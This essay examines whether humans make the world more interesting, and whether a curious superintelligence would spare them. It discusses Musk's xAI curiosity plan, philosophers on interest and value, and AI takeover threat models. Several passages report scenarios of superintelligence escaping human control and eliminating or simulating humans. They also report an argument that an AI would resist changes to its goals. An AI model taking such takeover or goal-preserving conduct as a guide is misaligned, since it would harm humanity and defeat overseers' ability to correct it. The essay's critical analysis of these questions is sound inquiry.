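# Whether the world is more interesting with humans in it, and whether that makes it better

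## The claim that humans make the world more interesting

Humans are the most capable beings on Earth, but some people who build artificial intelligence expect that to change within decades. That change would raise the questions of whether more powerful beings would let humans go on existing and whether the world would be any better for having humans in it. One answer to both is that a world with humans is more interesting than a world without them.

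The dispute is about post-human futures, in which humans are extinct or survive alongside or under more capable beings, such as AIs, uploaded minds (human minds copied into computers) or altered descendants. A successor is a being or civilisation that replaces humanity as the most capable on Earth or beyond.

### Who has made the claim

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the claim at least three times in 2023, the year he launched the AI company xAI. In April he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he planned to create an AI named TruthGPT that would try to understand the nature of the universe. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he thought such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe".

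Musk made the claim a second time on 12 July, in an hour-long live audio discussion on Twitter with two members of the US Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher (NBC San Diego, *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*). He said a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "just much more interesting than not humanity" (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk’s AI startup is about to release its tech*).

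Two days later, Musk repeated the idea in a longer talk introducing the xAI team. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying, "I think to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity." (A superintelligence is a machine mind far more capable than any human one.) Musk added that the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined are probably less interesting than humanity. A machine-made transcript of the talk on Readwise also includes his remark, omitted from Shin's article, that Mars "is just much less interesting than Earth with humans on it".

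Musk's first remark in that talk is about what a machine would find interesting, and he offered it as a reason to think a curious AI would be safe. In the remark about Mars, he gives his own opinion of two planets and doesn't mention a machine.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, starts from much the same observation but draws a different conclusion. He spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* for a 2025 essay by David A. Price about "cheerful apocalyptics", Price's term for people who are relaxed about the prospect of machines replacing humanity. Landymore repeats the main quotations in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. "We are the most interesting part of the universe right now," Sutton said, but he added that this may not last. If humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought "it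 would be OK", apparently meaning for humanity to give way. He saw nothing sacred in the human species, and he compared making AI to having children, whom no parent would want to be able to switch off.

People had used interest as an argument against humans long before that. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995) is a *Wired* profile of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to match human intelligence by 2040 and then displace humans as the dominant form of life. He thought this was the best thing people could hope for. The introduction has him asking whether anyone really wants more millennia of "the same old human soap opera". Someone who values interest may tire of something that has gone on for a long time and prefer whatever comes next.

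It is hard to say how many people think like Sutton and Moravec. Landymore reports that Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told the *Journal* that such people are few but hold very influential positions.

### The interest argument and the curiosity prediction

Behind Musk's remark about Mars lies an argument that he does not spell out. In premises, the interest argument runs:

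1. A world with humans in it is more interesting than a world without them.
2. Other things equal, a more interesting world is a better world.
3. Therefore, other things equal, a world with humans in it is better than a world without them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Sutton accepts the first for now but doubts that it will stay true. The second gets less attention than it needs. Landymore complains that the cheerful apocalyptics treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming, without saying why, that intelligent beings have an important part to play in the cosmos. A similar complaint applies to Musk, who does not say in the remarks above why interest should make a world better.

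The argument also depends heavily on the words "other things equal". Humans take up land, matter and energy that could go to something else. A museum with an old steam engine in its main hall is more interesting than one with an empty hall, but it may be less interesting than one with forty smaller machines in the same space. To show that a world with humans is better all told, the interest argument needs the further premise that nothing else made from the same resources would be worth more.

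The curiosity prediction is the forecast that a curious superintelligence would keep humans because it would find them interesting. The evidence for or against it comes from how such minds work and what training does to them. The interest argument is a separate claim about what is good. An experiment on an AI might show what the AI was inclined to do, but it could not settle whether the interest argument is right.

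Even if the interest argument is sound, a superintelligence might destroy humanity because it might not care about what is good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who warn that superintelligence would kill everyone, expect roughly this. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they doubt that a superintelligence would value interest by default. If they are right, this weakens the prediction that a superintelligence would spare us, but it does not affect the argument's two premises, that humans make the world more interesting and that this makes it better.

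Even if the prediction is true, humans might survive in a world that is no better for containing them. Shin brings up the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer has killed all of humanity except five people, whom it torments forever for entertainment or perhaps revenge. If the motive is entertainment, the machine keeps humans because they hold its attention, as predicted, but hardly anyone would think that the five prisoners' presence improves the world.

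If a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise what is good and act on it, then a sound argument that humans make the world better by making it more interesting would also be a reason to expect humans to survive. But this assumes a lot about intelligence and morality, and the assumption needs its own defence.

Whether anyone may kill to bring about a better world is a separate question. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. Alexander thinks that nearly everyone would still want humanity to fight back if it could, and that they would be right, because the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept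 AI successors that did not want to replace humanity by force. Someone can therefore believe that a world of successors would be better than the human one and still think it would be wrong for the successors to seize it.

### Kinds of value

The second premise of the interest argument can mean several things, and a few terms from moral philosophy help to tell them apart.

A thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good because of what it leads to. A painkiller has instrumental value, since nobody would want one in a world without pain. The comfort it brings is plausibly good in itself. Many things have both kinds of value. A friendship, for example, may be good in itself and also useful when one friend needs help moving house.

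Welfare is how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. A toothache lowers a person's welfare, and a good night's sleep usually raises it. A stone has no welfare because nothing can go well or badly for it.

Something has impersonal value if it makes the world better, even if it doesn't make it better for anyone in particular. For example, a cave of enormous crystals on a planet that no conscious being will ever visit benefits nobody, but a person who thinks the universe is slightly better for containing it believes that the crystals have impersonal value. Many people, on reflection, do not believe this. They think the example is appealing because we picture the cave, and so imagine an observer who isn't supposed to be there.

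In these terms, the second premise can be read in two ways. On one reading, an interesting world is better because someone enjoys or learns from it. Interest is then instrumentally valuable, as a source of welfare or knowledge, and its value depends on who is there to benefit. If the only onlookers are successors who find humans dull, they will gain little from the interest of human life, though humans may still gain a great deal from it. On the other reading, interest has intrinsic and impersonal value, so a world full of interesting things is better even if nobody notices them. This reading gives humans firmer protection against a bored successor, but it also commits its defender to saying that unobserved crystals can make a world better.

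Neither reading is about how well human lives go for the people living them. Someone could think the world is better with humans in it solely because those lives go well, without needing the argument that humans make it more interesting.

### Four futures to compare

The claim that the world is better with humans in it is incomplete without a stated alternative. Four futures cover most of the alternatives people have in mind.

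| Future | What it contains | Who is conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Empty world | Stars, planets and rock | No one |
| Unconscious machines | Working technology, perhaps very intricate, that experiences nothing | No one |
| Conscious successors without humans | A civilisation of minds that are not human | The successors |
| Conscious successors with humans | The same kind of civilisation, with humans living beside or under it | The successors and the humans |

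These cases are simplified. If humans were gone but other animals remained, for instance, the planet would not count as empty, since many animals are probably conscious.

Alexander's essay makes the last three more concrete with two stories. In the pessimistic one, a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It has no experiences, makes no art, and does science only when that helps it make paperclips. In the optimistic one, AIs and human-machine hybrids settle the galaxy and remember humanity fondly. They have political squabbles and put up monuments. Their art is as far beyond present-day people as James Joyce's *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman, but it is still art. Humans either stay on Earth or die out. Astral Codex Ten treats the difference between those two endings as a detail, but whether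 the world is better with humans is a question about exactly that difference.

When the alternative is an empty world, "better with humans" means that it is better to have human lives than no conscious life at all. Musk makes this kind of comparison when he finds humanity more interesting than asteroids and Mars, which are lifeless. We can infer very little from this about how humanity would compare with a civilisation of machines. Most people would accept that human lives are better than no conscious life, although someone who believes that suffering outweighs everything good in human life would not. The claim is also not specific to humans, because conscious successors would improve on an empty world too.

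If the alternative to humans is unconscious machines, the claim depends on consciousness, and appealing to interest may not help it much. A galaxy of automated factories could be more intricate than anything in human history, and so might count as more interesting on some definitions, even with nobody there to be interested. Such a future troubles Alexander because he thinks the end of all consciousness would be a loss, "maybe a total loss". Musk has given a similar reason. In Walter Isaacson's account, published by TIME, Musk told Google's co-founder Larry Page that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe and that people should not let it go out. Page asked why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable, and accused Musk of bias towards his own species.

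Page's question changes the comparison to one between humans and conscious successors. The "flicker of light" argument gives humans no advantage there, because those successors would also preserve consciousness. Musk may now accept this. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

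Some disagreements about replacement are about which of these futures would arrive. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they care only about humans. They describe their values as broad and cosmopolitan, and say they oppose building superintelligence because they do not expect AIs to fulfil those values. They could agree with Page about the worth of a conscious, flourishing machine civilisation and still think that his hopes for one are badly mistaken.

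The claim that the world is better with humans is hardest to defend when the alternative is a world of conscious successors. That world already contains minds, and perhaps art and philosophy, so adding or keeping humans would have to improve it by more than the successors could with the same land and energy. How hard that is to show depends partly on the successors. Alexander points out that they might be closer to a single hive mind than a society of individuals, and that they might lack music, which may be an accident of how human brains developed. Humans would add a good deal to a world like that, but much less to the one in his optimistic story.

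According to a summary of Platt's article, Moravec expected the robots to preserve humanity by simulating human civilisation in extraordinary detail. It is hard to say whether this future includes humans, because that depends on whether the simulated people would be conscious and count as human, or would be mere records.

Sutton's "right now" matters most in this last comparison, as does the objection known as the cockroach analogy. Cockroaches also add to the world's diversity, but people do not consider that much of a reason to protect them. If a successor were as far above humans as humans are above cockroaches, the diversity that humans add might be just as weak a reason to protect humans.

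## What it means for a world to be interesting

The interest argument works only if "interesting" means the same thing in both premises. Suppose humans make the world more interesting in the sense that people enjoy hearing about them, but a world is better for being interesting in the sense of having a rich structure. Both premises could then be true without supporting the conclusion.

"Interesting" has at least three possible meanings here. Interest may be a response in someone who is paying attention. It may be a property of what that person is attending to, such as its novelty, its power to surprise or its structure. Or it may be a value in itself, so that calling a world interesting already says something good about it.

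### A response in an observer

In *The Interesting and the Pleasant* (2023), the philosopher Lorraine Besser argues that interest belongs to experiences rather than things. She imagines two women who read the same biography of the novelist Jack Kerouac. Ingrid is enthralled, compares its events with those in the novels, and plans to read all ten current biographies. Anna learns that Kerouac left his daughter behind, can't take an interest in anything else about him after that, and has to force herself to finish. Since both women read the same book, Besser concludes that the book can't be what makes Ingrid's experience interesting. The difference comes from what each reader brings to it, including her values, expectations and curiosity.

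Besser thinks that interesting experiences share a feeling she describes as cognitive arousal, in which parts of the mind that were at rest start to work. The feeling need not be pleasant. Coming across a snake sunning itself on the path can be interesting partly because it is uncomfortable. She thinks there is no set method for producing the feeling.

Besser allows that a book can be called interesting in a looser sense if people tend to find it interesting to read, much as a pleasant temperature is one that people tend to find pleasant. But both qualities need someone to experience them. In Erraticus' *An Experience Is ‘Interesting’ but the World Is Not* (2018), she asks how a book could be interesting without being read.

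On this view, a world contains more interest when more of its inhabitants find things interesting, whether or not the inhabitants are interesting themselves. Humans do well by that standard because billions of them follow football, gossip about their neighbours and read biographies, while a lifeless galaxy contains no such interest. Successors capable of fascination would also do well, perhaps better than humans.

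Besser argues that interesting experiences are good in themselves and good for the person who has them. Her evidence is what such experiences feel like, and in particular that people who have them want more. She compares this with pleasure, whose value we recognise but can't explain by anything further. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good in itself, can reply that interest is just another pleasure. One of them, Ben Bramble, holds that pleasures are more varied than we realise and that we are bad at detecting them in ourselves. Besser answers that psychologists and economists use "pleasure" for what feels good, and that stretching the word to cover an uneasy fascination would hide a separate source of value.

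Even if she is right, her view supports the interest argument only modestly. It makes interest part of welfare, so being interesting would give humans no further, impersonal claim to exist.

### A property of the thing

If interest is only a response, people could make anything interesting by changing themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do once technology had solved every practical problem. Such people could abolish boredom by altering their own minds. Bostrom's example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City* who has rewired his brain to exult in carving perfect chair legs. Peer carves hundreds of thousands of them and is never bored. Bostrom thinks Peer's life is boring all the same, which implies that "boring" can describe something other than Peer's state of mind.

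Besser could reply that Peer's life is boring only in the looser sense that most people would find it boring. But if everyone had rewired themselves as Peer did, nobody would find it boring. Someone who thinks the life would still be boring in that case must be thinking of some property of the life itself.

It is hard to say what makes a world interesting. In *Infinite boredom?*, an early mailing-list post, Bostrom gave diversity, information and novelty as examples of the "objective correlates" of curiosity. He warned that it might be "overly anthropocentric" to assume that these would play a central role for a superintelligence or a society of uploaded humans.

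Novelty does not seem to be a property that a thing has by itself, because a thing is always new to someone. In a passage from *Deep Utopia* quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom tells his audience that his lectures will probably interest them less than the toy xylophone they received when they turned one. The xylophone may not have changed, but its owner has grown up. Surprise also depends on the observer, since an event surprises only someone who expected something else.

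Structure is a more promising basis for interestingness, because a snowflake has six arms whether or not anyone counts them. But most people find a grain of salt dull despite its very regular structure, so a defender of this view has to say which kinds of structure make a thing interesting, and formal measures of complexity give different results. *Deep Utopia* discusses the subject over many pages without settling it for every reader. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) credits those pages with convincing the reviewer that he or she was confused about which kind of interestingness to value.

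### Interest as learning

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) formally defines interestingness in terms of both the thing and the observer. On his account, something is interesting while it contains a regularity that the observer is still learning to use.

His definition depends on the idea of compression, which means describing the same data in fewer symbols. Newton's law of gravity compresses observations of falling apples, because anyone who knows the law can record each fall much more briefly. An observer who has learned a regularity needs fewer bits (ones and zeros) to describe the data that follow it. Schmidhuber calls data more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits that observer needs. He actually writes that beauty is "proportional" to the number of bits, but his examples show that he means the reverse. Interest is then the rate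 at which beauty increases:

I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

Here D is the data, O(t) is the observer at time t, B is the beauty of the data to that observer, and I is their interest. If time passes in steps, the most obvious measure of interest is the number of bits saved in a step:

interest = bits needed before the step − bits needed after it

Both numbers have to refer to the same data, since otherwise the observer could save bits just by looking at something simpler.

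Suppose a woman has a recording of a lamp that was on or off in each of 1,000 seconds. On the first day she sees no pattern and needs one bit for each second. On the second day she notices that the lamp is off in every fifth second, so she needs only 800 bits for the other seconds and perhaps 20 to state the rule. On the third day she sees that the whole recording is one ten-second pattern repeated a hundred times. She now needs ten bits for the pattern and perhaps 30 for the instruction to repeat it. On the fourth day she finds no further patterns.

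| Day | What she has learned | Bits she needs | Interest (bits saved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | 1,000 | – |
| 2 | Every fifth second is dark | 820 | 180 |
| 3 | A ten-second pattern repeats | 40 | 780 |
| 4 | Nothing new | 40 | 0 |

The recording interests her most on the third day and not at all on the fourth, although it hasn't changed. It has given her 960 bits of interest in total, and this total always equals the length of her first description minus the length of her last. Because a fixed recording has a shortest possible description, it can give an observer only a limited amount of interest, and it gives none once the observer understands it.

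Some recordings never become interesting. If the lamp had been off throughout, she would have needed very few bits from the start, with almost none left to save. If coin tosses had turned it on and off, she would almost certainly have needed about 1,000 bits however long she studied the recording. Schmidhuber's own examples of boring things are a dark room and a screen full of white noise.

A more capable observer might have spotted the ten-second pattern on the first day and lost interest in the recording by the second. Humans might similarly interest a far more capable mind only briefly. But unlike the recording, people keep doing new things, and these could continue to interest the observer if they contained regularities it hadn't already learned.

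Whether human life is like that is uncertain. Bostrom suggests that even a life with no room left for growth could resemble "a living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing under fixed rules. Schmidhuber's observer would tire of a real kaleidoscope after learning its rules, because the remaining variation would be random and no more compressible than coin tosses. Human history may be similar, with new wars and new marriages that all follow from the same psychology. Or people may keep inventing things, as they have in mathematics and music, that no one could have predicted from knowing their past.

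How well the formula describes interest in the ordinary sense is also uncertain. Schmidhuber described some of the evidence as anecdotal and proposed experiments to test whether people feel most rewarded when their predictions are improving fastest. The formula fits Bostrom's suggestion that a person might exhaust the interest of Shakespeare after a few decades of study. It fits less well with someone who still finds the sea interesting after looking at it every morning for forty years.

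One response is that this person still enjoys the sea but no longer finds it interesting. Bostrom draws a similar contrast between Shakespeare and tea: the 162,330th cup, on your 200th birthday, may be worth as much to you as one you drank a century earlier. If he is right, anyone defending humanity's continued existence should be wary of basing the case on interest, because human lives could remain enjoyable long after every observer had learned all they could from them.

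### Worlds that nobody sees

A world without observers contains no interesting experiences, so on Besser's view it is interesting at most in the sense that it would interest a visitor. Schmidhuber's formula can't assign it any interest, because it requires an observer who is learning. Only someone who identifies interest with structure can call such a world interesting as it stands. Whether being interesting would make that world better is similar to a question about beauty on which two Cambridge philosophers disagreed.

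Henry Sidgwick held that nothing is good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human could ever contemplate. He allowed that an artist may work without thinking about who will see the result. He also allowed that beauty may be objective, but by this he meant that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from them. Likewise, there might be a correct standard by which Peer's life is boring, even if nothing would be boring or interesting in a universe without minds.

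G. E. Moore, Sidgwick's former student, quotes these remarks and replies to them in Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". No human has ever lived in either world or ever could, and none will ever see them. Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one. He adds that if we could do nothing more valuable, we would have a duty to bring the beautiful world about.

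This is an example of his isolation test. To find out whether a thing is good in itself, we imagine it existing alone, without any effects on anyone, and ask whether its existence is good. A hammer fails the test because its value lies in what people do with it. If the beautiful world passes, beauty has value that does not depend on anyone's pleasure.

Moore grants that the beautiful world would be even better with people there to enjoy it. Humans would then add value by appreciating its beauty, but other beings who could appreciate beauty would do as well.

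He also came to think that unseen beauty matters much less than the example suggests. In the final chapter of the same book, he conceded that Sidgwick was largely right, because beauty that merely exists has negligible value compared with being conscious of it. In *Ethics* (1912) he went further, suggesting that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling and some other form of consciousness.

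We can run the same test on interest. Imagine two planets that nobody will ever see. One has branching rivers, violent storms and thousands of kinds of mineral, and the other is covered in smooth grey sand. Some people will feel that the first planet is better, but they may be responding to its beauty or, as with the crystal cave, picturing someone there to see it. With nobody to find the planet new or surprising, only its structure is left to make it interesting. Someone who thinks that unobserved structure makes a world better can count human cities in humanity's favour, but must also accept that rivers and storms make a world better.

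### Interesting and bad

The remaining possibility is that being interesting is valuable in itself. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom suggests that one purpose for people in a utopia could be to increase the amount of "interestingness" in the universe. This would be worth doing only if interestingness were valuable.

Wars and plagues are an obvious difficulty for the interest argument. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and it has fascinated historians ever since. If interest makes a world better, there was something good about the Black Death. This doesn't refute the argument, because its second premise is only that a more interesting world is better *other things equal*, which doesn't imply that the interest of a plague makes up for the deaths.

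A fairer test compares two wars that kill equally many people and cause equal suffering. One is full of brilliant manoeuvres and sudden reversals, and the other tediously repeats an earlier war. Someone who thinks that being interesting is good in itself has to say that the world with the brilliant war is slightly better. Many people would see no difference, or would find one only in the enjoyment and knowledge that later readers got from the story. In that case, the interest is good for the readers but doesn't make the war itself less bad.

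The essay *God Mode Is Boring*, on the forum LessWrong, makes a comparison more favorable to the view that interest matters. One of its imagined worlds, "Muzak & Potatoes", contains trillions of people whose lives are barely worth living. Another, "Galactic Westeros", is *Game of Thrones* on the scale of a galaxy, with great houses, betrayals and beautiful art born from struggle. It also has slaves and a great deal of misery, and its average welfare is only just positive. Anyone who prefers Galactic Westeros seems to be giving some weight to interest. But although the two worlds have similar average welfare, a slave in Galactic Westeros may be far worse off than anyone in Muzak & Potatoes. Galactic Westeros is easier to prefer when one imagines watching it than when one imagines being born there at random.

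In a footnote quoted by Bayesian Investor, Bostrom imagines an advanced civilisation that arrives on Earth and wants to preserve its psychopathic killers and death squads. The visitors think it would be a tragedy to replace "this rich natural diversity" with healthy, happy people living in peace. Bostrom calls their attitude "appallingly callous". He is writing about preserving nature, but the example applies equally to anyone who would prolong human misery because it is interesting to watch.

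Besser faces a version of the problem with people who find it interesting to read about Charles Manson's murders or look at pictures of dead bodies. She accepts that these experiences have some value for those who have them, though she thinks other values, including moral ones, may outweigh it. This doesn't imply that the murders made the world better in any respect, because the value she has in mind lies in the reader's experience, not in the crime. People can also get much of the same interest from fiction such as *Macbeth*, where nobody is actually killed.

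None of this refutes the premise that a more interesting world is better, other things equal. But much of the interest in human history comes from conflict and disaster, so other things are often not equal. Anyone who counts the interest of wars in humanity's favour must also weigh the deaths they caused.

### How interesting humans would have to be

"Humans make the world more interesting" can mean that humans add some interest to the world, that they are more interesting than whatever would replace them, or that they are the most interesting thing there is. These claims need very different amounts of support, because humans could add some interest while displacing something more interesting.

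The opportunity cost of using something is the value of its best alternative use. For the museum's steam engine, it is the value of the forty smaller machines that would fit in the same space. Suppose we could measure interest in units, and that the humans on an island add 10 units to the world, while successors could use the island for something that would add 15. The humans still add some interest, but keeping them on the island makes the world 5 units less interesting than it could have been.

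Sutton remarks that humans are the most interesting thing in existence "right now." Even if that is true, their successors might later build something more interesting from the same materials.

How serious the threat is depends partly on how scarce those materials are. Jupiter has more than 300 times the mass of the Earth, and successors could use a great deal of it before they needed the land that humans live on. Abundance reduces what successors would give up by keeping humans, but they would still give up something, since they could use the Earth in addition to Jupiter.

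A defender of humans can also point out that interest tends to fall with repetition. If successors had already built a thousand similar cities, one more might add less interest than humans would, even if the first city had added far more. Schmidhuber's formula supports this, because an observer who has understood one copy learns almost nothing from the next. But the successors could build something new instead, so humans would have to be more interesting than the best new thing the successors could replace them with.

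## Whether a curious superintelligence would keep humans

The prediction that a curious superintelligence would keep humans matters because humans may lose control of it, as Musk says he expects. If they could control it, they would not need it to find them interesting.

### How Musk has restated the prediction

In episode #2404 of Joe Rogan's podcast, released in October 2025, Musk said that nobody would ultimately control a digital superintelligence, any more than chimpanzees control humans. He thought people could still influence its values, and that the most important thing was for it to seek the truth. A month later he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that truth, beauty and curiosity were the three things that mattered most for an AI. He expected curiosity to help because "we are more interesting than not humanity", according to the transcript in The Singju Post.

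Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the Stripe co-founder John Collison. He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and he found it hard to imagine humans staying in charge once they had only 1% of all intelligence. He put his hope in xAI's mission to understand the universe. He argued that an AI with that mission would have to be curious, including about where humanity will go, and would therefore want humanity to continue.

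Musk called this probable rather than certain, and accepted that the AI might not stick to its mission. He also planned to remind Grok, xAI's chatbot, that humanity is its "daddy" and that it should expand human consciousness. He would then be asking the AI to care about humans directly, so his plan would not rely on curiosity alone.

In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk said humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, but that a truth-seeking and curious AI would "foster humanity". The interviewer reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Musk replied that the risk was not zero and that he had decided to look on the bright side.

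Quartz reports that by May 2024 xAI, the company with this mission, had given up its status as a public-benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose as well as to profit. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, a few days before the Patel interview came out. SpaceX's shares began trading publicly in June, and the AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, Gizmodo (2026) reported.

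### Four links in a chain

Musk moves quickly from a curious AI to a great future for humanity. Four claims connect them:

1. The AI values understanding the world.
2. Humans are worth understanding.
3. Understanding humans requires keeping them.
4. Keeping humans means letting them live well.

The prediction that humans will survive depends on the first three claims, and Musk's hope for a great future depends on the fourth as well. Suppose someone gives the first claim a 70% chance, and each later claim a 70% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Humanity's overall chance of a good future would be higher, because a superintelligence might treat people well for reasons unrelated to curiosity, such as kindness or a bargain.

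### Whether the AI would value understanding

A superintelligence would have to learn about the world, since it could achieve very little otherwise. But it might value learning only as a means to other things.

In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a calculation can do the work that curiosity does in people. The value of a piece of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by having it:

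value of information = expected result of choosing with it − expected result of choosing without it

One of their examples is an odd-looking patch of soil that takes an hour to dig up and has a one in a hundred chance of hiding treasure worth 500 hours' wages. A curious person might dig just to find out what is there, but a mind without curiosity would dig too, because the hour's work would earn it five hours' wages on average. Such a mind could also notice that investigating oddities for no particular reason is sometimes useful, and set aside time for it.

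Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about novelty. They imagine a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind of cheesecake without repeating any. It would then turn the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake. Anyone who watched only the first million years might think it loved variety.

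An AI that studied humans in this spirit would stop once nothing more it could learn about them would change its decisions.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out a curious AI, since they accept that large language models may come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did. But they say that even a curious AI might well replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. This is hard to reconcile with another part of their essay, where they argue that an AI that wanted only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wanted happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have a similar reason to stay curious. Their argument is therefore stronger against the idea that curiosity would arise by itself than against Musk's plan to build it in.

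Scott Alexander doubts that anyone knows how to build curiosity into an AI. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), published three days after Musk's talk introducing xAI, he points out that developers shape AIs by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, and that many different goals can produce the rewarded behaviour. He imagines an AI that discovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test of curiosity. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, in which case it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. It might instead be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters. Or it might look for complexity, and replace humans with random noise.

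Schmidhuber's definition of interest avoids the last of these problems, since noise contains nothing to learn. But Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a similar loophole, where something dull satisfies the definition better than humans do.

Alexander says every AI developer faces this difficulty, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it worse. An AI that follows orders is useful for office work now, so its makers can find its faults before it becomes very powerful. They could also order it to be curious, and to stop if it began dissecting people. If they instead made it curious from the start, they would have no way to stop it.

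Musk had two reasons for preferring curiosity to an explicit morality. One was that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and Alexander sympathises with that. The other was the "Waluigi effect", the theory that teaching an AI a goal makes it easy for the AI to flip to the opposite one. Alexander sees little evidence for this theory, and notes that a curious AI could also flip, and come to prefer boring moon rocks to interesting humans.

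Patel questioned what truth-seeking involves. He said that some physicists in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany were good at finding the truth about physics, but people would not want such scientists to become more and more powerful. Musk answered that those scientists could not escape the systems they were in. He expects future training to check an AI's designs against the laws of physics, a test nobody can cheat. That would reward an AI for being right about rockets, but it is much less clear that it would make the AI want to know what becomes of humanity.

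### Whether humans would be worth understanding

An AI that valued understanding above everything else would still have to choose what to study. In the essay *AI Needs Us?*, Tom Dekan argues that an AI that wanted to maximise its knowledge would avoid destroying humanity. One commenter objects that, by the same reasoning, the AI would turn human atoms into computers to calculate more and more digits of pi. Dekan replies that an AI could become superintelligent only by valuing the study of increasingly complex things, so it would prefer humanity to pi. But an AI could be able to understand complex things without preferring them.

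Humans would also have to compete with whatever the AI could create. When Patel asked whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk said they were more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that humans were less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Another of Dekan's commenters compares humanity to rocks and planets, relics that nobody designed to be interesting. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might want to replace humans with intelligent lizard-people. It might also be interested in the wrong part of us, and grow a trillion fingers in vats if fingerprints turned out to be our most complex and unpredictable feature.

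Yudkowsky and Soares argue more broadly in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient way to achieve a goal. In chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than an AI alone. Doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone. If the superintelligence wanted diverse perspectives, it could design AI minds that differed from one another far more than humans do and used much less energy.

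Musk's best reply is that humans use few resources. He told Patel that destroying humanity would free up only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots or solar cells, and that the AI would lose all the information associated with humanity. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million varieties of robot, but he also imagined those robots taking other star systems while humans stayed on Earth. For the AI to keep humans, they only have to be worth more to it than whatever else it could do with the resources they use, even if they aren't the most interesting thing in the universe.

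Those resources could be a tiny share of the total. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a successor could leave the Earth its sunlight and still collect almost all of the Sun's output.

But giving up even a small share of its resources could matter to an AI. An AI that wanted as many cheesecakes as possible would value its billionth planet as much as its first, because it could make as many cheesecakes from each. Abundance protects humans only if extra resources become less valuable to the AI as it gets more of them. This is plausible for a curious AI, since its millionth laboratory would probably teach it less than its first. The argument that humans need only a small share of resources is therefore stronger if the AI is curious, but it gives no reason to expect an AI that sees no value in humans to keep them.

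Another weakness is that keeping humans would be most burdensome and risky for a superintelligence when it was new. It would probably have little beyond the Earth's own resources, and humans might still be able to switch it off or build a rival.

A superintelligence could easily support all eight billion humans, but if it could learn what it wanted from a few thousand, curiosity would give it no reason to keep the rest. So the reply that keeping humans would take few resources supports the survival of a sample, and of humanity as a whole only if the AI wants to study a whole civilisation.

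### Whether understanding humans requires keeping them

The AI might not even need a sample of living humans if it could study copies. Alexander predicts that a curious superintelligence would scan every human and then vaporise the originals as unnecessary and inconvenient. It would use the scans to run many rough simulations, and perhaps a few detailed ones, to learn the general principles of intelligent life. Next it would simulate a trillion other intelligent beings. Eventually it would lose interest in all of them and take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

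The people in the rough simulations might not be conscious. Alexander compares these simulations to the computer game SimCity, whose citizens are little more than bundles of preferences about traffic. He doesn't know whether more detailed simulated people would be conscious, and he thinks the AI wouldn't care.

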